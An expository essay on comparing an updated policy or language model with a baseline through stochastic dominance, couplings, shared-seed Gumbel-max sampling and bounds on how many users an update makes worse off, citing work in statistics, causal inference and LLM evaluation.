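A dominating policy can make more than nine in ten users worse off. Let $n$ users score $1, 2, \dots, n$ under the baseline, and let the new scores be $1.5, 2.5, \dots, n + 0.5$. The new policy dominates because its score at each rank is higher by 0.5. Now suppose the user who had 1 gets the top new score, and the user who had $k$ gets $k - 0.5$, for each $k$ from 2 to $n$. Then $n - 1$ of the $n$ users lose 0.5 each.

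So $n - 1$ users lose 0.5 each, and one user gains $n + 0.5 - 1 = n - 0.5$. The fraction made worse is $(n-1)/n$. The average change is

$$\frac{(n - 0.5) - 0.5(n - 1)}{n} = \frac{0.5\,n}{n} = 0.5,$$

exactly as it would be if everyone had gained 0.5. With a thousand users, 999 lose half a point and one gains 999.5. The fraction can get as close to 1 as we like but can't reach it, since a policy that made everyone worse off would lower the average.

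The losses can also be much larger than the average gain. If the new scores are $1 + \delta, 2 + \delta, \dots, n + \delta$, with $\delta$ between 0 and 1, the same reshuffling lowers $n - 1$ users' scores by $1 - \delta$ each, while the average rises by $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.01$, the policy still dominates the baseline even though all but one user lose 0.99 of a point.

These examples need a scale long enough for one user to gain a great deal. On a scale of one to five stars, nobody can gain more than four stars. If nine users in ten lose, the gains average at most 0.4 stars across all users, so the losers can lose at most about 0.44 stars each on average. A dominating policy therefore can't make nearly everyone much worse off on a short scale. That is somewhat reassuring when the outcome is a rating, but less so when it is money or years of life, where one person's gain can be very large.

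### Several scores at once

A developer usually cares about more than one score. If an answer can be helpful or unhelpful, and safe or unsafe, then one answer is clearly at least as good as another only if it is at least as helpful and at least as safe. A helpful but unsafe answer and an unhelpful but safe one are therefore incomparable, so thresholds no longer suffice to define dominance.

The replacement is the *increasing set*, a set of outcomes that contains every outcome at least as good as any of its members. One distribution dominates another if it gives at least as much probability to every increasing set. Strassen's theorem holds here as well. Roch proves it for a finite number of outcomes by treating probability as a fluid that flows through pipes from each outcome of one policy to the outcomes of the other that are no better. If the first policy dominates the second, all of the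 fluid can get through, and the amount in each pipe is the probability that the coupling gives to that pair of outcomes.

Checking each score separately can miss a loss. Suppose half of the baseline's answers are both helpful and safe, and the other half are neither. Half of the new model's answers are helpful but unsafe, and the other half are safe but unhelpful. Helpfulness and safety both stay at 50 per cent, but the share of answers that are both helpful and safe falls from a half to zero. Neither model dominates the other, and every pairing of baseline answers with new ones includes some losses, because each baseline answer that was both helpful and safe must be paired with a new one that lacks one of the two.

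The number of inequalities grows quickly. A single score with three levels needs two, but Tarp and Østerdal count 18 for two scores with three levels each. For two scores, Range and Østerdal give an algorithm whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible outcomes.

The link between distributions and pairings is quite general. In *Coupling Theory, Optimal Transport, and Strassen's Theorem Beyond Regular Orders*, Jaffe and Raban (2025) examine the probabilist Thorisson's working hypothesis that "each meaningful distributional relation should have a coupling counterpart", and show that it can narrowly fail. One of their cases ranks one infinite sequence above another if it is at least as good from some point onwards, which is how one might compare two learning systems in the long run. For orders like this one, the inequalities guarantee a coupling that avoids losers with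 probability as close to 1 as desired, but there may be no coupling that avoids them with certainty. This problem does not arise for finite lists of scores.

### Anonymity plus statewise dominance

The quantile coupling also gives a strong reason to accept dominance as a standard. Suppose an evaluator ranks policies in a consistent order. It ranks a policy at least as high as any other that the policy matches or beats in every state, and it ranks two policies equally if they have the same distribution of outcomes, a condition called anonymity. Shen, Van Oosten and Wang (2024) prove in *Partial Law Invariance and Risk Measures* that such an evaluator must respect first-order dominance.

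Let $X$ dominate $Y$. Take a uniform random number $U$ that is itself part of the state of the world, and define two imaginary policies with returns $\tilde X = Q_X(U)$ and $\tilde Y = Q_Y(U)$. Write $\succeq$ for "ranks at least as high as" and $\sim$ for "ranks equally with". Then

$$X \sim \tilde X \succeq \tilde Y \sim Y.$$

Both equalities hold by anonymity, since $\tilde X$ has the same distribution as $X$, and $\tilde Y$ has the same distribution as $Y$. The middle step holds because $\tilde X$ is at least as high as $\tilde Y$ in every state. So $X$ ranks at least as high as $Y$.

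For the ten users, the argument is short enough to put in words. The shifted world is better than the baseline for everyone, so it ranks higher. The reshuffled world has the same distribution as the shifted world, so it ranks equally with it. Therefore the reshuffled world ranks above the baseline. Anyone who doubts that conclusion has to give up one of the premises, and anonymity is the natural one to give up, because it is the premise that treats the two worlds as equally good. (Philosophers also dispute how far statewise reasoning should go: *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) rejects one strong statewise principle because it conflicts with stochastic dominance.)

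#### Where the proof needs enough states

The proof assumes that the state of the world contains a uniform random number. This holds if the state space is *atomless*, meaning that any event with positive probability contains events of every smaller probability. The proof also works with a finite number of equally likely states, because we can sort the outcomes instead of drawing $U$. Tarsney makes the same point in terms of permutations, noting that a dominating option becomes statewise dominant once we divide the states finely enough into equally likely ones and rearrange them.

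The argument can fail when there are only a few states and their probabilities are unequal. *Optimal measure preserving derivatives revisited* (Beare, 2022) gives an example from finance with two states, which have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Let $Y$ pay 1 in the more likely state and 2 in the other, and let $X$ pay 2 in the more likely state and 1 in the other. $X$ dominates $Y$ because it is more likely to pay 2. But no other payoff has the same distribution as $Y$, because a payoff can only pay 1 with probability 2/3 and 2 with probability 1/3 by paying 1 in the more likely state and 2 in the other. Anonymity therefore provides no other payoff to compare with $X$ in place of $Y$.

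An evaluator can then meet both conditions and still rank the options in the wrong order. Suppose the evaluator gives the likelier state a weight of 1/3 and the other a weight of 2/3, as the market prices do in Beare's example. The evaluator values $Y$ at 5/3 and $X$ at 4/3. More money in either state raises the value, so the evaluator respects statewise dominance, and it satisfies anonymity trivially.

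The argument works if we use a coin toss to split the likelier state in two, which gives three equally likely states in which $Y$ pays 1, 1, 2 and $X$ pays 2, 2, 1. Anonymity then requires the evaluator to rank $Y$ equally with a payoff of 2, 1, 1, and $X$ is at least as good as that in all three states. Beare doesn't regard the need for a suitable probability distribution over states as a strong requirement in practice, because such a distribution can approximate any other as closely as we like. The requirement is even weaker for AI systems, since language models generate plenty of random numbers.

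#### When the probabilities are uncertain

Another reason to doubt anonymity is that some probabilities may be poorly known. Shen and colleagues consider a portfolio manager who has enough data on ordinary property insurance to estimate its losses with confidence, but only a short price history for a certain stock. Even if the two have the same estimated distribution of losses, the manager shouldn't have to treat them as equally risky, because the estimate for the stock may be badly wrong. Shen and colleagues therefore apply anonymity only to outcomes whose probabilities are well known, and the derivation holds only for those outcomes.

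An evaluator of AI systems can be in the same position. A failure rate of one in a thousand might come from millions of logged conversations or from a simulation that nobody has checked against real use. There is less reason to call a new policy better if it dominates the old one only according to the simulation, and an evaluator can hold this view without caring about individual users.

### The notions in order of strength

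Four of the comparisons form a chain, in which each implies the next:

1. Statewise dominance: the new policy does at least as well in every state.
2. Dominance within each context: for each user, prompt or group taken separately, the new distribution of scores dominates the old one.
3. Pooled dominance: the new distribution dominates once we mix all contexts together.
4. A higher mean.

The first implies the second by the easy half of Strassen's theorem, applied within each context. Under the actual pairing, no case does worse than its baseline, so dominance follows. For the next step, if context $c$ accounts for a share $p_c$ of cases, the pooled curve is the weighted average $F(x) = \sum_c p_c F_c(x)$, which can't rise if no context's curve rises. The last step follows from the utility condition with $u(x) = x$.

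*Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) separates the two middle notions in a different setting, choosing a rule for making decisions from sample data. It first compares the rules' loss distributions separately under each possible state of the world. A decision-maker willing to assign probabilities to those states can instead combine each rule's distributions into one and compare the rules on that.

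None of the steps holds in reverse, and the table gives a counterexample for each. Its last column adds another popular standard, that the new policy is more likely than not to do better, or $P(X > Y) > 1/2$.

| Update | Statewise | Within each context | Pooled | Higher mean | More likely than not to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten users, shifted world | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes (100%) |
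| One question, 60% right to 80% right, independent runs | no | yes | yes | yes | no (32%) |
| Coding answers rise from 4 to 9, equally common medical answers fall from 8 to 5 | no | no | yes | yes | no (50%) |
| A constant score of 5 becomes 6 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise | no | no | no | yes | yes (90%) |
| The reshuffled world reversed: nine users gain 0.5, one loses 9.5 | no | no | no | no | yes (90%) |

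Pooling the coding and medical scores hides the update's harm to medical answers, as it hid the loss with prompts A and B earlier. The pooled scores go from {4, 8} to {5, 9}, but medical answers fall from 8 to 5 while coding answers rise from 4 to 9.

The step from contexts to the pool, like the step from users to groups, assumes that the mix stays the same. Suppose a new model is right on 95 per cent of easy questions instead of 90, and on 40 per cent of hard questions instead of 30, so it dominates on both kinds. People may bring harder questions to a better model. If the share of easy questions drops from 80 per cent to 50, overall accuracy falls from 78 per cent to 67.5, and someone who compares last year's logs with this year's would wrongly conclude that the model had got worse.

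Per-user expected improvement doesn't fit into the chain because it neither implies pooled dominance nor follows from it. The reshuffled world has pooled dominance, but nine users' expected scores fall. Conversely, if every user's constant score of 5 becomes 6 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, every user's expected score rises to 5.4, but the pooled distribution doesn't dominate because scores below 5 have become possible. Per-user expected improvement does follow from dominance within each user's own conversations, and it implies a higher mean if users keep their old shares of the total.

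#### More likely than not to do better

Pooled dominance and a majority of improvements don't imply each other, so the last column of the table doesn't follow the stepped pattern of the others. The question with 80 per cent accuracy and the coding update both have pooled dominance without a majority of improvements. The last two rows have a majority of improvements without dominance, and in the last row even the mean goes down.

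If the two outcomes are independent, a policy that dominates the baseline wins against it at least as often as it loses. To see why, suppose the baseline competes against an independent run of itself. By symmetry, it wins as often as it loses. If we then replace one side with a dominating policy, that side's chance of winning can't fall and its chance of losing can't rise. In the single-question example, the dominating policy wins 32 per cent of the time and loses 12 per cent. Because of ties, a dominating policy may still win less than half of the time.

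In head-to-head tests such as the HarmBench comparisons, if the new model dominates on every prompt and the runs are independent, it should win at least as often as it loses, apart from sampling noise and the judge's mistakes. Pooled dominance doesn't guarantee this. The tests compare answers to the same prompt, but pooling discards which prompt each answer came from, so a model could dominate in the pool and still lose on nine prompts in ten.

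Another weakness of accepting updates by win rate is that a series of accepted updates can lead back to the original policy. Suppose policy A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, policy B 1, 6 or 8, and policy C 3, 5 or 7. In independent runs, C beats A, B beats C, and A beats B, each with probability 5/9. A developer who accepts every update that wins more than half of its comparisons could therefore replace A with C, C with B, and B with A. A sequence of dominating updates can't return to the original distribution, because each update lowers the cumulative curve somewhere and never raises it.

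## What counts as the same episode under two policies

To say that a conversation would have gone better under the old model, we need a fact about a conversation that never took place. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, ask a similar question in medicine: would a treatment policy learned by a computer have killed patients who survived under their physicians' policy? Running the other policy afterwards doesn't settle this, because the policies and the world they act in are partly random, so the second run may turn out differently by chance rather than because the policy changed.

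For language models, an evaluator can partly solve the problem of matching episodes. A program generates the random numbers used to sample each answer, so the evaluator can give two models the same numbers. But whether a particular answer got worse then depends on how the program uses those numbers to choose words.

### Runs that drift apart

A computer's random numbers usually come from a generator that produces a fixed sequence from a starting number, the *seed*. Running two policies with the same seed gives them the same episode only as long as both runs use the same numbers for the same purposes.

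*Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes a simulated epidemic in which reusing the same sequence of random numbers fails to match two runs. In the baseline run, the first number leads to person 1's infection, the second sets that person's incubation time, and the third determines whether person 2 falls ill. In the other run, person 1 is vaccinated and is not infected, so the program skips the incubation draw and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2 may therefore fall ill in only one of the runs, although nothing in the model connects the two people. Even a useless vaccine could change person 2's outcome if the program made an extra draw to check whether the vaccine worked.

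Their remedy is to compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2", so that skipping one draw does not change the others. Someone must then decide which events in the two runs count as the same. Suppose a patient sees one nurse in the first run and a different but equally infectious nurse in the second. If the label names the appointment, the patient has the same luck in both runs. If it names the patient and the nurse, the patient gets a fresh draw, and there is no longer an answer to whether this patient would have escaped infection. Buffalo and colleagues regard this matching as a modelling choice that nobody can automate. Some events have no counterpart in the other run. If a vaccine saves someone who later has children, the children exist only in the run with the vaccine.

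Conversations diverge in the same way. A user who gets a different first answer will often ask a different second question, and by the fifth message the two runs may have little in common except the user.

### Giving two language models the same luck

For a single answer to a fixed prompt, the evaluator can control all the randomness. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, describe the process with a causal model. At step $i$, model $m$ reads the prompt and the text so far, $S_{i-1}$, and computes a probability for every *token* (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. A sampler then picks one:

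$$D_i = f_D(S_{i-1}, m), \qquad T_i = f_T(D_i, U_i).$$

Here $D_i$ is the list of probabilities, $T_i$ is the chosen token, and $U_i$ is random noise reserved for position $i$. For a given $m$, the prompt and the noise determine the whole answer, so we can hold them constant and change only $m$. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, had used a similar model to ask how a story would have gone if the language model had given its heroine a different name.

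In practice the evaluator runs both models with the same seed. This is a coupling, so each model still gives each answer as often as it would if run separately. If the models have different vocabularies, the evaluator has to translate between them.

A weakness of matching random numbers by position is that, after one model adds a word, the two models use the same numbers for different decisions. If one model writes "The answer is 7" and the other "The correct answer is 7", the random number that picks "7" in the first answer picks "is" in the second.

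#### The Gumbel-max sampler

The sampler $f_T$ can take many forms. The one Corvelo Benz and colleagues use, *Gumbel-max*, gives each token $k$ a random bonus $g_k = -\log(-\log u_k)$, where $u_k$ is uniform between 0 and 1. It then picks the token with the highest total

$$\log p_k + g_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the model's probability for that token. Bonuses of this form follow the Gumbel distribution, and they make token $k$ win with probability exactly $p_k$. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, samples this way by default. In a coupled run, both models get the same bonuses.

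Gumbel-max has a property that Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*. Suppose the sampler picked token $i$ under probabilities $p$, and we replace these with another model's probabilities $q$ but keep the noise. The pick can change to token $j$ only if

$$\frac{q_j}{p_j} > \frac{q_i}{p_i},$$

so $j$'s probability must have grown by a larger factor than $i$'s. This holds because the bonuses stay fixed, and $j$ can overtake $i$ only if $\log p_j$ gains more than $\log p_i$ does. For example, if a model that gives "A" 60 per cent and "B" 40 per cent picks "A", a model that gives them 70 and 30 per cent must also pick "A" with the same noise.

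### Success rates of 0.8 and 0.9

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer. The old model is right with probability 0.8 and the new one with probability 0.9. Under Gumbel-max, a model with success rate $p$ is right when

$$g_{\text{wrong}} - g_{\text{right}} < \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The right-hand side is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$ for the old model and $\log 9 \approx 2.20$ for the new one. With shared noise, the left-hand side is the same for both, so the new model is right whenever the old one is.

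Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove this for every sampler with counterfactual stability. If two models have success rates $p < p'$, then under shared noise the better model wins with probability $p' - p$ and never loses. With independent noise, it wins with probability $p'(1-p)$ and loses with probability $p(1-p')$.

| Noise | Both right | Only new right | Only old right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
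| Shared | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Independent | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% |

Neither model changes between the rows. With independent noise, the new model loses in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent of paired runs, and with shared noise it loses in none. So a test that counts losing runs partly measures how the evaluator handles seeds.

The 8 per cent describes something users could notice. If people ask the old model a question in March and the new model the same question in April, the two runs are independent, and 8 per cent of people will see a right answer followed by a wrong one. They might blame the update, but if everyone had asked the old model both times, 16 per cent would have seen the same thing (0.8 × 0.2).

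Sharing noise also makes the average difference easier to measure. That difference is 0.1 in both rows, but its variance per pair of runs is 0.25 with independent noise and 0.09 with shared noise. To estimate it with a standard error of 0.05, we would need 100 independent pairs but only 36 coupled ones. In general, if $R$ and $R'$ are the two models' scores,

$$\text{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R - R') = \text{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R - R') + 2\,\text{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R, R').$$

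Pairing seeds therefore reduces variance only if the two models do well on the same runs. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) reports the same condition for economic simulations.

### The coupled evaluation study

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this on six models from the Llama family. Three had about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and the other three were compressed copies of the largest. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering many school and university subjects, with ten seeds per question.

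On the college computer science questions, sharing noise gave an equally accurate estimate of the gap between the two smallest models with 40 per cent fewer samples. The reduction was as much as 75 per cent for very similar models, but there was essentially none for very different models because their scores were uncorrelated even with the same noise. In the Qwen family, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed by at least 10 per cent for about 40 per cent of model pairs on the computer science questions, 61 per cent on school mathematics and 32 per cent on programming.

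In a second experiment, the Llama models answered 500 questions that people had asked chatbots, again with ten seeds each. GPT-4o judged pairs of answers and could declare a tie. With independent noise, the 8-billion-parameter model and its 8-bit copy ranked joint first, with average win rates of 38.6 and 38.3 per cent. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7 and 35.6 per cent, and only the original ranked first. The other four models kept their ranks. Shared noise also produced 24 per cent more ties between the original and the 8-bit copy, as we'd expect if similar models often write the same text when given the same noise.

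Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage in ordinary comparisons may come partly from the randomness of sampling. They also construct an example with two questions, each with two possible answers, where the order changes much more:

| Model | Success on question 1 | Success on question 2 | Average success | Win rate, independent | Win rate, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
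| A | 40% | 100% | 70% | 15.5% (third) | 5.3% (first) |
| B | 48% | 90% | 69% | 15.7% (second) | 2.3% (third) |
| C | 50% | 89% | 69.5% | 16.2% (first) | 3.0% (second) |

The ranking with shared noise agrees with average success, while the ranking with independent noise puts A last, although A has the highest average. I think this error comes mostly from the win rate, which counts wins and ignores losses. When each answer either succeeds or fails, wins minus losses equals the difference in success rates under either kind of noise, so it always ranks the models A, C, B. An evaluator could therefore correct the ranking by using wins minus losses, without changing the seeds. When answers can have three or more levels of quality, even wins minus losses can depend on the pairing.

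### Is the answer only a convention?

With more than two possible outcomes, counterfactual stability no longer prevents losses. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, give the example of a treatment with three outcomes:

| | Bad | Better | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without treatment | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| With treatment | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Treatment stochastically dominates no treatment. But stability still allows a patient who would have had the "better" outcome without treatment to have the "bad" one with it, because treatment lowers the probability of "better" by a third and leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged. Under the Gumbel-max model, this happens to one patient in 55.

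Another mechanism harms nobody, because it leaves 90 per cent of patients' outcomes unchanged and moves the other 10 per cent from "better" to "best". This is a *maximal coupling*, which *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021) defines as making the two outcomes agree as often as possible. In this example, it also satisfies counterfactual stability. The two mechanisms produce identical results in any clinical trial, so no trial could determine whether the treatment harms one patient in 55 or none.

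A serious objection to claims about single episodes is that data can't show how an episode's outcome under one policy relates to its outcome under another. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) calls the choice between mechanisms that fit the same data "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". In its invented drug trial, average health is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6, with the same spread around each. Alice took the dose of 4 and scored 5. The trial data fit equally well whether patients keep their ranks when the dose changes or the ranks reverse. If patients keep their ranks, Alice would have scored 6.9 at the higher dose, and that dose makes nobody worse off. If the ranks reverse, she would have scored 12.6, and the higher dose makes about one patient in six worse off.

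Researchers have looked for reasons to prefer one mechanism. Oberst and Sontag favour Gumbel-max over the simpler method of dividing the range from 0 to 1 into one interval per outcome and drawing a random number to pick one. With that simpler method, the counterfactual can change if we list the outcomes in a different order. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) argues that Gumbel-max is the unique natural choice if we assume a classic theory of decision-making, in which a chooser adds random noise to the value of each option and picks the option with the highest total. But this is an assumption about the mechanism, which we can't determine from the data.

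#### The evaluator controls the sampler

Corvelo Benz and colleagues could give a better reply for language models, where the evaluator chooses the sampler and so doesn't have to guess at a hidden mechanism. If the old model samples with Gumbel-max, then "with this seed, it would have answered correctly" is a fact about a program, and anyone with the model can check it.

This answers the objection for one reply to a fixed prompt, but the result depends on the sampler. A different sampler could leave each model's distribution of answers unchanged and still change which answers got worse. A developer who reports that no answer got worse under shared seeds should therefore name the sampler.

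The reply doesn't extend to human users or the outside world. Nobody can restart a person from the same seed to see how they would have responded to a different answer. When an agent sends emails or trades shares, the recipients and the market add their own randomness, and an evaluator must assume a mechanism that generates it in order to pair the runs.

Oberst and Sontag's own experiment shows how wrong the result can be. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and trained a new treatment policy on the records, with blood glucose and diabetes status hidden. They then used Gumbel-max to reconstruct what would have happened to each patient under the new policy. Ten per cent of the patients had died but would most likely have survived according to the reconstruction, even though the new policy was worse than the one in the records. In one case the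 reconstructed patient went home soon after the new policy stopped treatment, although the real record showed dangerously low glucose. The errors came mainly from the missing data, not the choice of Gumbel-max, and the method was useful for its intended purpose of flagging cases for doctors to review. But the accuracy of any claim that a particular patient would have lived depended on the accuracy of the patient model.

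A more cautious approach is to consider every mechanism that fits the data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) computes the lowest and highest probability that any such mechanism gives to a counterfactual outcome. In one example, an outcome ordinarily has a 60 per cent chance, and Gumbel-max gives it 65 per cent after taking into account what was observed. Across all the mechanisms that fit the data, the probability ranges from 0 to 100 per cent. Two further assumptions about the mechanism narrow it to exactly 60 per cent, but the data can't test those either.

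### Per-user expected improvement

Per-user expected improvement avoids the problem because it compares averages instead of single runs. In symbols, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{new}} \mid c] \ge \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{base}} \mid c] \quad \text{for every } c,$$

where $c$ is a user or a prompt. Each side concerns one policy, so we can estimate the two separately, and no choice of seeds or sampler mechanism affects the result. The question with success rates of 0.8 and 0.9 counts as an improvement in both rows of the earlier table.

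Medical statisticians draw nearly the same distinction. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm by comparing a person's outcome with the outcome they would have had under a default action or policy, which requires pairing the two outcomes. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast this with *interventionist* harm, which occurs when a patient gets a treatment with a lower expected benefit than the alternative, given what is known about that patient. Researchers can detect interventionist harm with an experiment, but they generally can't determine how many patients suffered counterfactual harm.

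The two notions lead to different decisions when losses count for more than gains. Suppose an evaluator again counts each loss three times as heavily as each gain. Per hundred runs of our question, the update scores +10 with shared noise and 18 − (3 × 8) = −6 with independent noise, so this evaluator would approve the model in the first case and reject the same model in the second. If gains and losses count equally, the score is +10 in both cases. Per-user expected improvement therefore can't give extra weight to individual runs that go from right to wrong.

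It also depends on what $c$ includes. If $c$ is a prompt, we can run both models on it as often as we like. This is harder with live users, who bring a given problem only once and whose experience with one model affects how they use the next. A randomised trial can compare the average results of users who are alike in the recorded features. But if an update helps experienced programmers and confuses beginners, and nobody recorded experience, the average may rise for every recorded type of user while beginners do worse. If $c$ instead included the random seed and everything else that affects the outcome, we would be back to comparing single episodes.

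Checking every prompt takes many runs. With success rates near 0.8 and 0.9, a true difference of 0.1 is only two standard errors from zero after 100 independent runs of each model. A test of 1,000 prompts would then need 100,000 runs per model, and even if the update had changed nothing, about 23 prompts would look worse by two standard errors or more. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that when a model has to choose between two single-token answers, we can read its probabilities directly instead of sampling. For longer answers, sharing seeds can reduce the number of runs needed when the models are similar. It doesn't change the quantity we are estimating here, because the difference between two averages is the same under any pairing.

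## How many users a dominating policy can make worse off

After an update, a company may want to know how many users are worse off than they would have been without it. Companies usually evaluate changes with an *A/B test*, in which they randomly assign some users to the old policy and the rest to the new one, then compare the results. With enough users, the test measures both distributions of scores accurately enough to show whether the new policy dominates, but it can't count the users made worse off, because each user appears under only one policy.

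Suppose half the users click on a link in each version of a website. *What's the Harm?*, by Nathan Kallus of Netflix and Cornell University, points out that the change may have affected nobody, or it may have made half of all users start clicking and the other half stop. Testing a million more users would not show which happened. But the results do limit how many users the change could have made worse off, and knowing something about the users can narrow those limits.

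### Limits for success or failure

Let each user's outcome be a success or a failure, such as renewing a subscription or cancelling it. Write $\mu_0$ for the baseline's success rate, $\mu_1$ for the new policy's, and $h$ for the fraction made worse, meaning users who would succeed under the baseline and fail under the new policy. If the rates are 0.8 and 0.9, $h$ is the only unknown:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails | Total |
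|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline succeeds | 0.8 − h | h | 0.8 |
| Baseline fails | 0.1 + h | 0.1 − h | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

No entry can be negative, so $h$ is between 0 and 10 per cent. In general,

$$\max(\mu_0 - \mu_1,\, 0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \min(\mu_0,\, 1 - \mu_1).$$

The upper limit holds because a user who loses a success must succeed under the baseline and fail under the new policy. The lower limit holds because, if the success rate falls by 5 points, at least 5 per cent of users lost a success. Some pairing of outcomes reaches each limit, so the two success rates alone can't narrow the range. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these limits to a 2004 paper by Gadbury and colleagues.

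When the only outcomes are success and failure and the success rate rises from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$, fewer than half of users can be worse off. Their share is at most the smaller of $\mu_0$ and $1 - \mu_1$, which can't exceed the average of the two, $(1 - (\mu_1 - \mu_0))/2$. With more than two possible outcomes this limit no longer holds, and with enough of them all but one of $n$ users can be worse off.

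When outcomes are partly random, $h$ can be partly due to chance. The same model can be right in one run and wrong in another independent run, so a positive $h$ doesn't by itself show that an update made anything worse.

### Limits for other scores

Similar reasoning works for scores with any number of levels. Pick a threshold $t$. Anyone who scores below $t$ under the new policy and above $t$ under the baseline is worse off. There must be at least $P(R_{\text{new}} < t) - P(R_{\text{base}} \le t)$ such users, so

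$$P(R_{\text{new}} < R_{\text{base}}) \;\ge\; \sup_t \big[P(R_{\text{new}} < t) - P(R_{\text{base}} \le t)\big],$$

where "sup" means the largest value over all thresholds, or the value approached if there is no largest. Anyone who scores $t$ or less under the baseline and $t$ or more under the new policy is *not* worse off, which gives the upper limit:

$$P(R_{\text{new}} < R_{\text{base}}) \;\le\; 1 - \sup_t \big[P(R_{\text{base}} \le t) - P(R_{\text{new}} < t)\big].$$

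Kallus derives these limits from a 1981 theorem by Makarov and shows that they are the tightest possible. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of the Treatment Effect* (2024) shows how the formulas for success and failure follow from Makarov's.

If the new policy dominates, then $P(R_{\text{new}} < t) \le P(R_{\text{base}} < t) \le P(R_{\text{base}} \le t)$ at every threshold $t$. No difference in the first formula is then positive, so the lower limit is zero. Conversely, if the lower limit is zero, some pairing of outcomes leaves nobody worse off, so by Strassen's theorem the new policy dominates the baseline or has the same distribution. We can therefore conclude from pooled scores that somebody is worse off exactly when the new policy neither dominates the baseline nor has the same distribution.

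The wider the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, the fewer users a dominating policy can make worse off. For the ten users who scored 1 to 10, the largest gap is 0.1, so up to nine can lose, as they do in the reshuffled world. If the new scores had been 4 to 13, the gap at $t = 4$ would have been 0.4, and at most six could have lost.

Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, illustrates the missing information with two bell curves. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 under both policies, the new average is 0.5 higher, and each user's two scores are jointly normal. The new policy dominates, but the effect on individuals depends on the correlation between a user's two scores, which an A/B test doesn't reveal:

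| Correlation | Share of users made worse | Average change for the tenth with the worst changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | +0.5 |
| 0.9 | 13% | −0.3 |
| 0.5 | 31% | −1.3 |
| 0 | 36% | −2.0 |
| −1 | 40% | −3.0 |

If we drop the assumption that the scores are jointly normal and keep the same two curves, the share can be as high as 80 per cent. The last column is an expected shortfall of *changes*, so unlike the expected shortfall of scores, it depends on how each user's score changes.

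### Two groups of users

Suppose a service has two equally large groups of users, A and B. An update raises the success rate from 50 to 90 per cent in group A and lowers it from 90 to 70 per cent in group B.

| | Baseline | New policy | Least possible share made worse | Greatest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Group B | 90% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| Everyone, from pooled rates | 70% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
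| Everyone, from group rates | 70% | 80% | 10% | 20% |

The pooled success rate rises, so the new policy dominates. The pooled figures are compatible with no user being worse off, but the group figures rule this out. Group B's success rate fell by 20 points, so at least a fifth of its members, or a tenth of all users, went from success to failure.

The general formula averages the limits over groups. If group $c$ has share $p_c$ and success rates $\mu_0(c)$ and $\mu_1(c)$,

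$$\sum_c p_c \max(\mu_0(c) - \mu_1(c),\, 0) \;\le\; h \;\le\; \sum_c p_c \min(\mu_0(c),\, 1 - \mu_1(c)).$$

The lower limit adds up the losses of the groups that got worse on average. To prove from such data that an update made some users worse off, we therefore have to find a group whose average fell. When every group improves, harm may still be common in some of them. *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) describes two groups of patients in which a drug raises the success rate by the same 60 points, yet harms a significant portion of one group. (With a gain that large, the portion can't exceed 20 per cent.)

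A developer who could tell the groups apart might give the update only to group A. The overall success rate would then be 90 per cent instead of 80, and at most 5 per cent of users would be worse off than under the baseline. Kallus warns, though, that tailoring a policy to every recorded characteristic is often infeasible for operational, ethical or reputational reasons.

### Why better covariates rarely settle the number

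Covariates are recorded characteristics such as age or language. Using more of them can rule out possible effects but can't add any, so it can't widen the true range. Richardson, Hudgens and colleagues (2014) explain in *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* that any effect compatible with data that include the covariates is also compatible with the data we get by ignoring them.

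Covariates seldom narrow the range enough. Within a group, the distance between the limits is the smallest of $\mu_0$, $1-\mu_0$, $\mu_1$ and $1-\mu_1$. It is zero only if one of the policies always succeeds or always fails for that group. In both groups above, it is 10 percentage points. To reduce the range to a single value, the covariates would have to predict every user's outcome with certainty under at least one policy, and a user's language or subscription plan won't do that. In a simulation in *What's the Harm?*, the range runs from 0 to 50 per cent when the covariates carry no information and shrinks to a single value, 25 per cent, as they become perfectly predictive.

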